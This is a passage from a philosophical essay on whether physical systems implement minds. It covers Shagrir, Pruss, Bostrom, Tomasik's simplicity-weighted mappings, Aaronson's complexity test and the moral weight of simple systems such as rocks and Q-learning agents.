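| AND on both groupings | Middle, high | Middle | 0 AND 1 gives 0 | 1 AND 1 gives 1 |
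| AND or OR | Middle, low | Middle | 0 AND 0 gives 0 | 1 OR 0 gives 1 |

The same voltages carry out four ANDs under one grouping and alternate between AND and OR under the other. Every output is 0 in the first computation and 1 in the second. Both groupings use ordinary ranges of voltage and satisfy the strong conditionals.

Shagrir suggests that someone could use gates like these to build a system that implements two automata, each sufficient for a mind. One mind might see a red ball while the other sees a blue one, and neither would need to know about the other. Chalmers accepts such cases, and in effect assigns each mind to a system paired with an automaton it implements. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which of the two minds the machine really has.

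Shagrir says he has no proof that his construction extends to complex automata, and the gates he describes don't seem to be enough. Most computations need some way to turn a 1 into a 0, which no combination of AND and OR gates can do. No gate could invert its input on both groupings, because a middle input would require an output voltage that was both high and low. The input counts as 0 on the first grouping, so the output would have to be high to count as 1. The same input counts as 1 on the second grouping, so the output would have to be low to count as 0.

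Shagrir describes a gate that he takes to compute NAND on the second grouping, meaning that it gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. But by his description, two middle inputs produce a middle output, so on that grouping two 1s give a 1.

Four voltage ranges would solve the problem, but one of the groupings would have to join non-adjacent ranges, which Shagrir wanted to avoid. Alternatively, each wire could carry two independent quantities, such as a signal's strength and frequency. The machine would then implement two complex automata, but Chalmers's comparison with a computer running two programs seems fair in that case.

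Two minds in one machine would still be awkward for anyone trying to help. Shagrir describes the extra minds as deluded and without effects of their own, so they couldn't tell us they were there. A change that relieved one mind's pain might cause pain in the other. We could perhaps live with a few such cases, but if every brain contained an unlimited number of hidden minds, we could never have any idea whether we had done more good than harm.

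One proposal is to count only the most detailed automaton that a system implements, given some standard physical theory of its parts. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because it implies that someone would not have a mind if a few of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

Relabelling is a less serious source of extra minds. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) describes a device with two inputs and one output, each with two possible positions. There are eight ways to label the positions as true and false. Four make the device a version of AND, and four make it a version of OR. From this he argues that if a computer has a mind, it has many, possibly with opposite thoughts. But unlike Shagrir's two groupings, all eight labellings describe one pattern of causes and effects, so a functionalist can count it once.

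### Counting copies

Even when we know what a mind is, it can be hard to say how many there are. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism can't give the correct count when there are two minds. He imagines a universe that contains one mind, A, made of parts that are fully described by their inputs, outputs and states. He then adds an exact duplicate, A*, so far away that neither affects the other, so there should now be two minds.

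Pruss finds a third system, which he calls A**. Each part of A** pairs a part of A with the matching part of A*. The pair is in a given state when both halves are in that state, and it counts as broken if they ever differ. They never do, because A and A* are deterministic and receive the same inputs. A** therefore goes through the same states as A for the same reasons, so functionalism implies that it is also thinking.

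The ethical consequences get worse as the copies multiply, because every combination of copies forms another such system. Ten copies of a mind in pain would give 1,023 sufferers, and thirty would give more than a billion. Anyone trying to reduce the number of minds in pain would have to treat the thirtieth copy as vastly more important than the first.

One might object that A** isn't a single system. Pruss responds by connecting its two halves, A and A*, more closely. He ties their inputs together, and then their outputs. He also imagines a person who watches both halves and would blow them up if they ever differed, so that A** really would break. In case one watcher seems too few, he adds more, one for each pair of parts. The watchers never have to act. Pruss thinks it absurd that their presence could create a mind, or that the mind could vanish if one of them fell asleep.

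The sleeping watcher resembles the rusty chain in Maudlin's machine, so a functionalist who counts only the active parts can again reply that the watchers contribute nothing. Without them, what happens in each half of A** depends only on that half and the shared inputs, so A** has no causal organisation beyond what A and A* already have. We can therefore decline to count a system again if it divides into halves that don't affect each other and each contain the whole automaton. Pruss would object that this means looking inside the parts, when functionalists are supposed to care only about what the parts do. It does, but functionalists already have to look inside the parts to some extent to exclude the bucket that sells drinks.

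Pruss admits that his argument covers only deterministic systems, since two copies with random parts wouldn't stay synchronized. He finds it hard to believe that every conscious mind must contain something random.

Pruss's other argument starts with one electronic mind. He imagines doubling every chip and wire, then cutting the joints between the two sets one at a time until they are connected only at the inputs and outputs. He thinks any answer to how many cuts it takes to make a second mind would be arbitrary. He says there can't be half a mind at the midpoint, because the new mind either has the same sophisticated thoughts as the original or doesn't think at all.

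Bostrom imagines almost the same operation and draws the opposite conclusion. He splits each wire of a computer lengthwise and slides insulation between the halves. He concludes that there is one mind before the insulation goes in, because the halves can't respond differently to different signals, and two minds afterwards, because they can. If the insulation separates only part of the machinery for part of the time, only the corresponding part of the experience occurs twice.

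This gives a plausible answer to another of Aaronson's questions in Johnson. Suppose a computer simulates your brain three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors. There is one mind if it votes after every small operation, because the three runs keep merging, and there are three minds if it votes only at the end.

Bostrom also allows fractions of a mind. He imagines a computer with unreliable components, such as an AND gate that gives the right output 99 per cent of the time, and supposes that by luck they all behave perfectly throughout a run. If we gradually make the components more random, the computer eventually stops implementing the program, but there is no natural point where it stops. He suggests that the amount of experience falls smoothly, so that a system might have 0.85 of a mind.

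A person deciding how to act can use a fractional number of minds more easily than one that jumps suddenly at a point nobody can justify. This is so even though 0.85 of a mind is hard to imagine, and Pruss would say there is no such thing. The number of minds doesn't have to be whole, as long as it doesn't grow whenever we think of a new way to group the same parts.

### Good or bad

Most choices about how to read a code have no moral importance, because nobody is harmed if we choose the wrong reading. Tomasik gives the example of a machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010. We would normally say that it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if we swap 0 and 1, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13.

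The choice matters when the numbers are rewards. Tomasik describes an agent that learns from rewards, each stored as four binary digits. It takes an action three times, receives 0011, 0110 and 0111, and continues. The next three times, it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and then avoids the action. All six rewards are positive in an unsigned code, but the last three are negative in two's complement, a common signed code in which any number that starts with 1 is negative.

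| Rewards | What the agent does next | Unsigned code | Signed code | Signed code with 8 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011, 0110, 0111 | Repeats the action | 3, 6, 7 | 3, 6, 7 | 11, 14, 15 |
| 1111, 1011, 1000 | Avoids the action | 15, 11, 8 | −1, −5, −8 | 7, 3, 0 |

On the unsigned reading, the agent stops taking the action just after receiving its largest rewards. Tomasik says that this reading is possible but more complicated, so the signed one is more plausible. If we wrongly chose the unsigned reading, we might send the agent more 1111s out of kindness and punish it each time.

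The natural functionalist defence of the signed reading is that a bad experience is one that tends to make its subject avoid whatever caused it. Neither the digits nor the chemicals in a brain have any valence of their own. Tomasik mentions a hypothesis that bursts of dopamine signal that things have gone better than expected, and bursts of serotonin that they have gone worse. He notes that the roles could just as easily have been reversed. The chemicals' valence depends on how the rest of the brain responds to them.

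But we can infer from the agent's behaviour only which rewards are better than others, not which are good and which are bad. The last column of the table adds 8 to every number in the signed reading, so that none is negative. This reading fits the agent's behaviour equally well, because the agent still repeats the action after high rewards and avoids it after low ones. Yet 1000 is the worst punishment the agent can receive on the signed reading, and only the absence of any reward on the last one.

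To find that point, we need to know what the agent treats as neutral. If it could choose to receive no signal, and preferred this to 1111 but not to 0011, we could reasonably put zero between 1111 and 0011. An animal that works to switch off an electric shock gives us this kind of evidence, but we can't get it from an agent that always receives some reward and can never refuse one.

For some decisions the order is enough. If a farmer is choosing between two ways of housing the same hens, she only needs to know which they would find better. If she is deciding whether to breed more hens, she also needs to know whether their lives would be good or bad.

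## Weighting mappings by simplicity

Most rules for telling minds from rocks either accept a mapping or reject it, and it is hard to say where to draw the line. Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, avoids drawing one by proposing that every mapping from a physical system to a computation should count, but that contrived mappings should get very little weight. He designed the proposal for ethics, so it assigns a number to the moral value of what is going on in a system and doesn't determine whether the system has a mind.

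### The formula

Let p be a physical system and i a mapping, and let c(p, i) be the computation that p performs according to i. V(c) is the moral value of a computation c, which is negative if c amounts to suffering. The weight w(p, i, c) is a measure of how plausible the mapping is. Then

value of p = Σᵢ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c(p, i)).

The sum covers all possible mappings, and the weights for any one system add up to 1. Suppose a system had only two mappings. The first has a weight of 0.9, and under it the system performs a computation worth −10. The second has a weight of 0.1, and under it the system performs a computation worth 20. The system's value is (0.9 × −10) + (0.1 × 20) = −7.

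We still have to decide how to divide the world into systems. Two hens have a total weight of 2 if we treat them separately, but only 1 if we treat them as a single system.

Tomasik would let several things affect the weights, including reliability and counterfactual robustness, but simplicity matters most. A personal computer presumably uses the same rule everywhere to convert voltages into 0s and 1s. If we instead chose separately for each memory cell whether a high voltage means 0 or 1, we could interpret the memory as containing anything we like. But writing down those choices for a million cells would take a million extra bits.

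One way to measure this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces a given object. Here, the program takes a complete description of the physical system and produces the matching states of the computation at each step. If the shortest such program is K bits long, Tomasik suggests that we might set

w ∝ 2⁻ᴷ,

so that each extra bit halves the weight. No program can work out K in every case, so in practice we could only estimate it. Tomasik thinks it is better to approximate what we care about than to pursue something easier to calculate.

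He credits the general approach to Paul Almond, an independent writer. Almond uses the term "algorithm detector" for a program that extracts an algorithm from a physical system. If a short detector finds an algorithm in a system, many other detectors will find it too, but few will find an algorithm that only a very long detector can extract.

*Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009), a LessWrong post, recommended Almond's essays, and Almond explained in the comments why he preferred weights to a cut-off. He imagined a simulated mind that encrypts itself in many small steps, each of which makes it slightly harder to find. Picking one step as the point where the mind stops existing would be arbitrary. Almond held that the mind's measure falls gradually, because a shrinking proportion of all possible detectors would find it.

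Another reader, Silas Barta, suggested asking whether the detector is longer than the algorithm it finds. If it is, he argued, the detector is really the algorithm and the physical system is just background noise. He asked how Almond would feel about buying a computer whose every answer he had to check by hand. Almond replied that he would want his money back, but that this didn't support a cut-off. If the computer supposedly ran a program 10²¹ bits long, he would be just as unhappy to need a detector one bit shorter than that as one bit longer.

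### What a contrived mapping costs

Tomasik's example uses five gas molecules and a small Turing machine. The machine's condition at any moment consists of five numbers: the symbols on three squares of its tape, its internal state and the position of its head. At each of three moments, we simply declare that each molecule's position stands for whatever number we need. This takes fifteen declarations, and a fourth moment would take five more.

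The length of a mapping's description is easier to calculate for an inputless automaton with eight states. Naming one of eight states takes 3 bits, so listing the automaton's states over 100 steps takes 300 bits. If we use the list to label a rock's successive physical states, as Putnam did, the mapping has a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, before we scale the weights to add up to 1. Even if every atom in the observable universe were a rock with a mapping like this, the combined weight of the mappings would be negligible.

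But K is the length of the shortest program, and a list is not the shortest way to produce these labels. The automaton's rules give one successor for each of the eight states, which takes 24 bits, and the starting state takes 3 more. The mapping can contain these 27 bits, read the time from some clock in the rock, and apply the rules once per tick. Leaving aside a fixed number of bits for the instructions, the mapping is 27 bits long however long the run lasts, so its weight is about one in 134 million, vastly more than 5 × 10⁻⁹¹.

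| Mapping | Length for 100 steps | Length for a million steps | Work needed to find the current label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of labels for a rock | 300 bits | 3 million bits | Look up one entry |
| A clock in a rock, plus the automaton's rules | 27 bits | 27 bits | Apply the rules once for every step so far |
| Labels for a machine that really has eight states | 24 bits | 24 bits | Look up one entry |

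The last row is for a machine with eight kinds of physical state, each of which reliably leads to the right successor, so the mapping only has to label each kind. All three rows leave out the information needed to describe the physical states themselves, but on these figures the real machine's mapping is hardly any simpler than the one for the rock with a clock.

Tomasik remarks that a weight of 2⁻ᴷ favours computations that run for only a few steps, since even a gerrymandered mapping of a short run needs little data. This is true if the mapping lists each state separately. If it instead uses a rock as a clock and generates the states with a program, K depends almost entirely on the length of the program. A program for a human mind is presumably very long, so a mapping from a rock to a human mind gets practically no weight. But short programs can do elaborate things if they run for long enough,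 and 2⁻ᴷ penalises them very little.

Requiring counterfactual robustness doesn't solve this, because Chalmers's clocks, dials and input memories already satisfy the strong conditionals. Requiring separate parts that affect one another would exclude the clock. Tomasik could set the weight w to zero for any mapping that failed this requirement, but then the requirement, much more than simplicity, would be what excludes the rock.

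Another remedy is to compare the mapping's length with the program's, as Barta did, but without his cut-off. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, ranks mappings by their Kolmogorov complexity to give an objective account of what a physical system computes. Each of his interpretations assigns the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. What the machine would have done under other conditions must also correspond to what the physical system would have done.

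Millhouse (2018) returns to this criterion in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*. (The earlier paper had appeared online in 2017.) He explains that implementation is a matter of degree on his view, and that we should judge an interpretation's length relative to the machine's complexity. He admits that he had been vague about how to measure that complexity.

Relative length works well for large programs. An ordinary computer stores its program in memory, so the same short rule for reading voltages works for a small program or one a thousand times longer. The mapping that uses a clock has to contain the whole program, so it is about as long as the program itself. For the eight-state automaton, however, the real machine's mapping is also about as long as the rules, so relative length doesn't distinguish it from the clock's.

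Joslin objected in 2006 that real computers also need complicated mappings, because of features such as virtual memory. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. This seems right, since the computer keeps a record of where its data is stored, and a mapping can use that record instead of listing every location.

### How much computing it takes to apply a mapping

The real machine and the rock with a clock differ most in the last column of the table. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses this kind of difference to respond to triviality arguments, with a waterfall as his example.

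As with Putnam's rock, we can label the waterfall's states so that it counts as playing chess. Aaronson asks how we would use it to choose a move. We would have to convert the position on the board into an initial state of the water, let the water fall, and convert the final state into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any method of making these conversions would solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. Whether such a program exists doesn't depend on how an observer interprets the waterfall.

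Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems that computers can solve efficiently. They count a problem as one of the hardest if a device that solved it instantly would let a limited program solve all the others. The program has to be limited because any efficient program could otherwise ignore the device and solve the others by itself, and every problem would meet the definition. One popular limit is to let the program's memory grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of bits.

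Aaronson argues that if someone claims a chess computation is equivalent to a waterfall computation, the claim is empty unless they can show the equivalence using methods too weak to solve either problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts the same condition.

The rock with a clock fails Aaronson's test, since we could run the program just as easily with a stopwatch. The test also separates Chalmers's prime tester from the machine that only outputs zero, something the strong conditionals could not do. We could find out whether a number was prime by looking inside the prime tester, without doing any division, while the other machine's list of inputs wouldn't help us.

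Encryption isn't a problem for this approach either. Decrypting the state of a simulated brain takes much less computation than simulating the brain, so a computer running an encrypted simulation still performs most of the computation.

Limiting the computing a mapping requires doesn't exclude lookup tables. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum, as when someone knows a multiplication table by heart. We therefore need to limit the mapping's length as well, to exclude a rock paired with a lookup table. Aaronson notes that some versions of Kolmogorov complexity take time and memory into account. Leonid Levin's version adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. By this measure, running for a billion steps adds only about 30 bits, so excluding rocks whose mappings are short programs with long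 running times would require a steeper penalty on time.

Aaronson's reasoning is also mostly about problems that can grow without limit, whereas any actual brain is finite. For a brain of a given size, his test doesn't specify how much computing a system has to save us before it counts as performing the computation. This is less of a problem for weights than for a cut-off, because we could give a mapping more weight the more computing the physical system saves us.

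### When the laws of physics win

Tomasik also considers treating the weights as probabilities. We pretend that some computation c, under some mapping i, generated the physical system p, and ask how probable each combination is. Bayes' theorem gives

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i).

P(c, i) could again take the form 2⁻ᴷ, which favours simple computations and mappings. P(p | c, i) is higher when the computation predicts the system's physical states more exactly. Most computations leave some physical detail open. For example, if any voltage below 0.5 counts as 0, knowing that a cell contains 0 doesn't tell us its exact voltage, so we would have to assign a probability to each voltage it might have.

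Together, these two terms are meant to favor a computation that is neither trivial nor absurdly detailed. Tomasik fears that they won't, because scientists judge theories the same way and, with enough data, would prefer a theory that got every detail right.

Suppose a description of a circuit as 0s and 1s allows eight equally likely voltages at every moment. A physical description is 900 bits longer but predicts the voltage exactly. Each observation makes the first description eight times less probable relative to the second, which offsets 3 bits of the second's extra length. The two are equally probable after 300 observations. After 400, the physical description is 2³⁰⁰ times more probable.

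If we watch any system for long enough, nearly all the weight may go to a computation that is just the laws of physics, with a mapping that takes each physical state to itself. Tomasik grants that this is a reasonable view of what the system computes, but functionalists wanted a simpler description that people and silicon Martians could share. Described in full physical detail, a person in pain and a Martian in pain may have little more in common than either has with a rock.

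We could avoid this by asking how well a computation predicts only certain facts, such as behaviour or neural firing. But then someone would have to choose which facts to use, and the weights were supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

### Goals and facts about programs

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) applies Bayes' theorem to goals rather than computations. (Tomasik says early drafts of this work may have inspired some of his own proposals.) Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. To apply it, we need to know who has preferences and what those preferences are.

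Oesterheld works with cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells. Each cell has one of a finite number of values, and a fixed rule determines what the values will be at the next step. Nothing in such a world comes labelled as an agent, so he considers every finite set of cells at every moment. Let str be the pattern of values in one of these sets, and let u be a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world. Then

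P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str).

P(str | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise the goal u would choose the pattern str. P(u) is higher for goals with shorter descriptions. The pattern's welfare is the average of u over all possible goals, weighted by these probabilities, and the value of the world is the total welfare of all patterns at all times.

For example, suppose the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees starts with a probability of one in a million. If someone with this goal would be 10,000 times more likely than average to choose a thermostat, the probability that this is the thermostat's goal is one in a hundred. They would be no more likely than average to choose a rock, so the probability that this is the rock's goal stays at one in a million. The probability that the rock has the opposite goal, keeping the room from being at 20 degrees,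 also stays where it started, for the same reason. If the two goals are about equally simple, their contributions to the rock's welfare nearly cancel.

Something similar could happen in Tomasik's formula if, for every program that amounts to agony, there is one of the same length that amounts to delight. This wouldn't help people who think suffering matters more than happiness.

Oesterheld admits that P(u) and P(str) are ultimately subjective, and that P(str | u) depends on unresolved questions about what rational choice is. His formula is also impossible to compute, which makes it hard to check whether trivial agents with trivial preferences would dominate the total.

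One reason to expect this is that the formula counts overlapping patterns separately. A set containing an agent and some irrelevant cells nearby will have about the same probable goals as the agent alone. In a finite world, each cell that is not part of the agent doubles the number of such sets. An agent made of ten fewer cells than another would therefore count 1,024 times as much.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel start from a problem about how an agent should learn. An agent that treats itself as separate from the universe needs bridge rules, which are mappings from physical states to its observations. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics, and that a bridge rule for a random clump of dust is about as hard to specify as one for a robot. An agent that judged hypotheses by simplicity would therefore, at first, find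 it equally plausible that it was the dust or the robot. If Kosoy and Appel are right, description length alone is a poor way to tell contrived mappings from natural ones.

Kosoy and Appel's solution uses no bridge rules. They hold that value belongs to the computations that physical processes realise. In their framework, a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which facts about programs the physical world contains. Roughly, the world contains a fact about a program if the program could not have given a different output without some physical difference.

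Suppose a computer has just finished calculating a digit that takes years to find. The computer's state depends on whether the digit is 3 or 7, while a rock would be the same either way. So only the computer realises the fact, and we can tell this without comparing the lengths of any mappings. Aaronson's test gives the same result, since only the computer would help us find the digit.

For this to work, the agent has to treat the digit as uncertain, even though mathematics determines it. The framework represents this uncertainty with sets of probability distributions, which can express uncertainty that no single distribution can. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running, which would bring back the triviality objection.

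Kosoy and Appel designed their framework as a decision theory, and it is awkward in some ways as a guide to moral concern. Value depends on which computations are running, so two exact copies of a suffering mind count the same as one. This is close to the view that identical brains share a single experience, which Bostrom rejected. The original framework also required monotonicity, meaning that an agent could never judge the world worse for realising more facts about computations. The agent therefore could not prefer that a mind in agony not exist. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this requirement the framework's biggest limitation and offers new definitions that remove it.

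### Which language to measure in

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If we can write a translator from one language to another in 100 bits, switching languages adds at most about 100 bits to the length of any mapping. Mathematicians can often ignore a constant like this, but with weights of 2⁻ᴷ, a 100-bit difference changes a mapping's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

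How much the choice of language matters depends on the mappings. A patternless list of a million labels has a tiny weight in any sensible language, because only an enormous translator could make it short. But the mappings for the real eight-state machine and for the rock with a clock differ by only a few bits, so a different language could easily reverse their order. We could even design a language in which a single symbol stands for a mapping that interprets a particular rock as delighted.

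Almond looked for the language least biased towards particular uses by testing languages against each other without relying on a third. One reader replied that this would only replace one prejudice with another, because Almond really wanted a language that gave long descriptions to complicated things in the world. The language of fundamental physics might seem a good candidate, and it would suit anyone who agreed with Lewis that some properties are more natural than others.

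Pruss (2019), in *Isomorphism of inputs*, argues against weighting mappings by simplicity, using two electronic devices. Device A has nine lights and two rows of eight switches. We set a binary number on each row and press a button, and the lights show the sum. Device B also has a third row, with nine switches. Its lights copy the third row, and the first two rows aren't connected to anything.

Suppose B comes with a manual that says an input is valid only if the third row already shows the sum of the first two. To add 1 and 1, we set the rows to 00000001, 00000001 and 000000010, and the lights show 000000010. B gives the right answer for every valid input, so it seems to be an adder too.

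A functionalist could require the two devices to match on all inputs, including invalid ones. Pruss thinks this requirement is too strong. A bullet is an invalid input to a brain, and we shouldn't expect an artificial copy to suffer exactly the same damage.

The functionalist could also say that the manual's rule is too complicated. Pruss replies that ordinary switches are complicated too, if we describe them in terms of physics. He imagines a hydraulic adder with valves in place of switches. It clearly does the same thing as A, but a microphysical description of an open valve is likely to be much longer than one of an electrical switch. The difference may well exceed the length of the rule in B's manual. If so, any limit on length that admits the hydraulic adder will also admit B.

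This is a serious problem for measuring mappings by their length in the language of physics. The rule in B's manual and the clock mapping are both short because it takes few bits to say how to add. But B fails Aaronson's test. It doesn't save us from having to add the numbers, because whoever sets the third row has already added them. Reading the hydraulic adder's valves takes some effort, but the device does the addition for us.

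Pruss concludes that functionalism needs something like a manual for the brain, and that none exists in nature unless organisms have built-in purposes, as Aristotle thought. If Aaronson's test is sound, functionalists may not need a manual, because they can reject any description of the brain's inputs that requires someone else to do the brain's computation first.

### Why simplicity should matter morally

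Even with a perfect measure of simplicity, someone could ask why a simpler mapping should make a computation matter more. Tomasik compares his weights to Occam's razor. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists prefer the simpler ones.

Aaronson describes a theorem, proved by Leslie Valiant, that helps to explain why this works in science. Suppose we want to learn a rule from random examples, and we know that it belongs to a set of H possible rules. If we see

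m = (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set that fits them all will have an error rate of at most ε on further examples of the same kind. There are at most 2²⁷ rules that take 27 bits to write down, so about 2,300 examples are enough for 99 per cent confidence in 99 per cent accuracy. For rules of 300 bits, we would need about 21,000. When there are fewer rules to choose from, a bad one is less likely to fit by luck.

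If a short mapping has fitted a dog's brain so far, we have reason to expect it to keep fitting. A functionalist who thinks that only lawful mappings count can therefore treat shortness as evidence of lawfulness. But this doesn't give us a reason to care more about the shorter of two mappings when both will keep fitting. Scientists prefer simple theories because they want to find a true one. The mappings of a rock are not competing theories, since each is just an assignment of labels.

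Tomasik can answer that the weights express how much we care, and that we may change them if we don't like the results. A realist would need to treat each weight as the probability that its mapping is the one that determines what a system experiences. But the realist is looking for a law that connects physics to experience in every system, and the simplest law may not assign each system its simplest mapping. For example, a short law could assign a long mapping to an octopus's pain.

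Encryption also makes 2⁻ᴷ look odd as a measure of moral importance, because moving a key to another building could make someone's agony count for almost nothing. Suppose a computer runs a simulation of someone in agony, encrypted with a random 256-bit key. If the key is stored in the computer, the mapping can get it from there and doesn't have to include it. If the key is moved elsewhere, the mapping has to include it, which divides the weight by about 10⁷⁷.

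Almond accepts that a mind has less measure when it is harder to find, but says the mind would notice no difference. He thinks measure should affect what we expect. If two simulated copies of you are about to open a box, and the copy that will see a blue ball is much harder to find than the one that will see a red ball, you should expect red. Even if he is right, a victim who is harder to find is in just as much pain, and it is hard to see why that pain should matter less.

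The same problem arises with ordinary animals. If the mapping for a human brain needed 100 more bits than the mapping for a mouse's brain, the human computation would have about 10³⁰ times less weight than the mouse's. V would have to be larger by a similar factor for people to count at all.

A gentler penalty won't work if we count every mapping. The number of possible programs roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the weights have to fall about that fast to have a finite total. If the weight fell only with the square of the length, a 300-bit mapping would have a weight of 1/90,000, but there would be something like 2³⁰⁰ mappings of that length, nearly all of them contrived. Using gentler weights would therefore require a rule for excluding most mappings first.

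## Moral concern for simple systems

Even if philosophers agreed on a rule that excluded every contrived mapping, so that no rock implemented a human mind, a rock would still implement something. Chalmers says that every system implements a one-state automaton, and that most systems implement a two-state automaton. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks a mind needs a much more complex automaton.

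Even if a rock has nothing like a human mind, it might still matter very slightly because of the simple computations it plainly performs. Rules that restrict which mappings count don't exclude these computations, because the mapping from a rock to a two-state automaton can be short, lawful and easy to apply. Tomasik's formula also gives this mapping a high weight, so whether the rock matters depends on the moral value of the computation.

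On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes an automaton that moves from one state to another whatever its input. We can find this automaton in any physical process by choosing a moment and mapping everything before it to the first state and everything after it to the second. He suggests that each such computation may have so little value that all of them together hardly count. But he also considers accepting that together they count for more than anything else, because they occur everywhere in physics while computations like ours are extremely rare.

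### The falling ball

Another of Tomasik's examples, reinforcement, has more to do with minds. Roughly, reinforcement occurs when the results of an action make an animal more likely to repeat it. Reducing Suffering uses a much cruder definition, in which a system that does X continues to do X, and to a greater degree. A falling ball meets this definition if X is falling, because the ball speeds up from about 10 metres per second after one second to about 20 after two.

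Suppose the ball hits the ground after five seconds. It has stopped falling, so nothing has reinforced its falling. We can still make it fit the definition by letting X be "falling before five seconds, or lying on the ground afterwards" and counting more time on the ground as a greater degree of X. Tomasik calls this a joke interpretation. Like Putnam's mapping, it depends on an "or", and any good rule about mappings should reject it.

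No such rule will exclude the falling ball, because the description is short and would also be true if we dropped the ball tomorrow or from a different window. If it is wrong to say that the ball undergoes reinforcement, the definition of reinforcement is at fault. A better definition would require the outcome of an action to change what the system does later. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often in future, but a ball that is dropped again falls exactly as it did before.

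That excludes the ball, but a very small computer program satisfies it. Tomasik's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* discusses a standard kind of program called a Q-learning agent. For each action in each situation, it stores an estimate of how much reward the action will bring, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. After acting, it adjusts the estimate. Suppose the estimate for an action is 2, the program receives a reward of −5, and it moves the estimate halfway towards that reward. The new estimate is −1.5. If another action has an estimate of 0, the program will now choose that one instead. It has learned to avoid the first action, and we can describe it this way without using an odd mapping.

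To answer the objection that a conscious agent also imagines what its actions would lead to, Tomasik adds a function named ImagineTakingAction, which only looks up the same stored number. He also writes two lines of code in which an object checks its own "mood" and smiles or cries accordingly, so that it technically reflects on its feelings. *Consciousness & the small network argument*, a 2007 paper he mentions, showed that many scientific theories of consciousness would count a network of fewer than ten neurons as conscious. The paper treats this as absurd, and as a sign that the theories leave something out. Tomasik thinks such a network would have a very low degree of consciousness.

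### A sum with invented figures

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks how we should judge the magnitude of AI suffering, how much weight to give it and how to count the systems at risk. The same kinds of question arise for simple systems, whatever they are made of. Tomasik's weights suggest a sum for each type of system:

total = number of systems × weight of the mapping × value of each system.

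Every figure in the table below is invented. In this example, all the systems are suffering, and one person's suffering has a value of 1. The complexity column gives each system's complexity relative to a person's. The value of a system's suffering is that relative complexity raised to the power k, so a higher k makes the value fall faster as systems get simpler.

| System | Number | Weight | Complexity | Total if k = 1 | Total if k = 2 | Total if k = 3 |
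|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 1 | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Insect | 10¹⁹ | 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁸ | 5,000 |
| Two-state system | 10⁴⁰ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 0.00001 |

If value is proportional to complexity, the two-state systems matter over a million billion times as much as all the people. If it is proportional to the square of complexity, they matter twice as much. If it is proportional to the cube, all 10⁴⁰ of them combined matter far less than one person. The weights affect these results much less than the exponent k does. Raising a weight from 0.5 to 1 only doubles a total, while raising k by one divides the two-state total by 10¹⁵.

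Reducing Suffering's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics* estimates that the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and that Earth has about 10³⁰ bacteria, 10¹⁹ insects and 10¹⁰ humans. The atoms would therefore matter as much as all living humans if each had 10⁻⁷⁰ of a human's value. The same would be true of bacteria at 10⁻²⁰ each and insects at 10⁻⁹ each. Nobody's intuitions can distinguish 10⁻⁷⁰ from 10⁻⁹⁰, but that difference determines whether the atoms together matter as much as all humans or far less than one.

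It is also unclear how many systems to count. A one-kilogram iron ball contains about 10²⁵ atoms, which all speed up as it falls, so we could count one case of crude reinforcement or 10²⁵. The essay on Reducing Suffering raises a similar difficulty about particles. Some physicists regard them as disturbances in fields that fill all of space, and it isn't obvious how many subjects a field contains. Tomasik concedes that adding up the welfare of separate parts is ultimately misguided, but the best alternative he has found is to count larger wholes as well.

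He also argues that either the smallest or the largest things probably matter most in total, because a simple function usually has its maximum at one end of its range. This is true of every column in the table, but only because each column uses the same k throughout. If value fell in proportion to complexity down to insects and was zero for anything simpler, insects would matter most.

### Whether value can reach zero

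Tomasik discussed this possibility with Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was investigating what kinds of beings its grants should try to help. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* records that they agreed on much. Both were physicalists and functionalists about consciousness. They expected it to vary along many dimensions and to have no sharp boundary, just as face recognition software has none. They also suspected that they would care more about some kinds of conscious system than others.

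Muehlhauser thought a system needed certain features, interacting in the right way, to be conscious at all, but Tomasik thought everything was conscious to some degree and that features such as reinforcement learning increased that degree. He pictured concepts as regions in a many-dimensional space, where a thing fits a concept better the closer it is to the centre. Since nothing is infinitely far from the centre, everything fits a little. As an illustration, a human might fit "conscious" 99 per cent and an electron 0.01 per cent, while a turtle might fit "mammal" 0.1 per cent.

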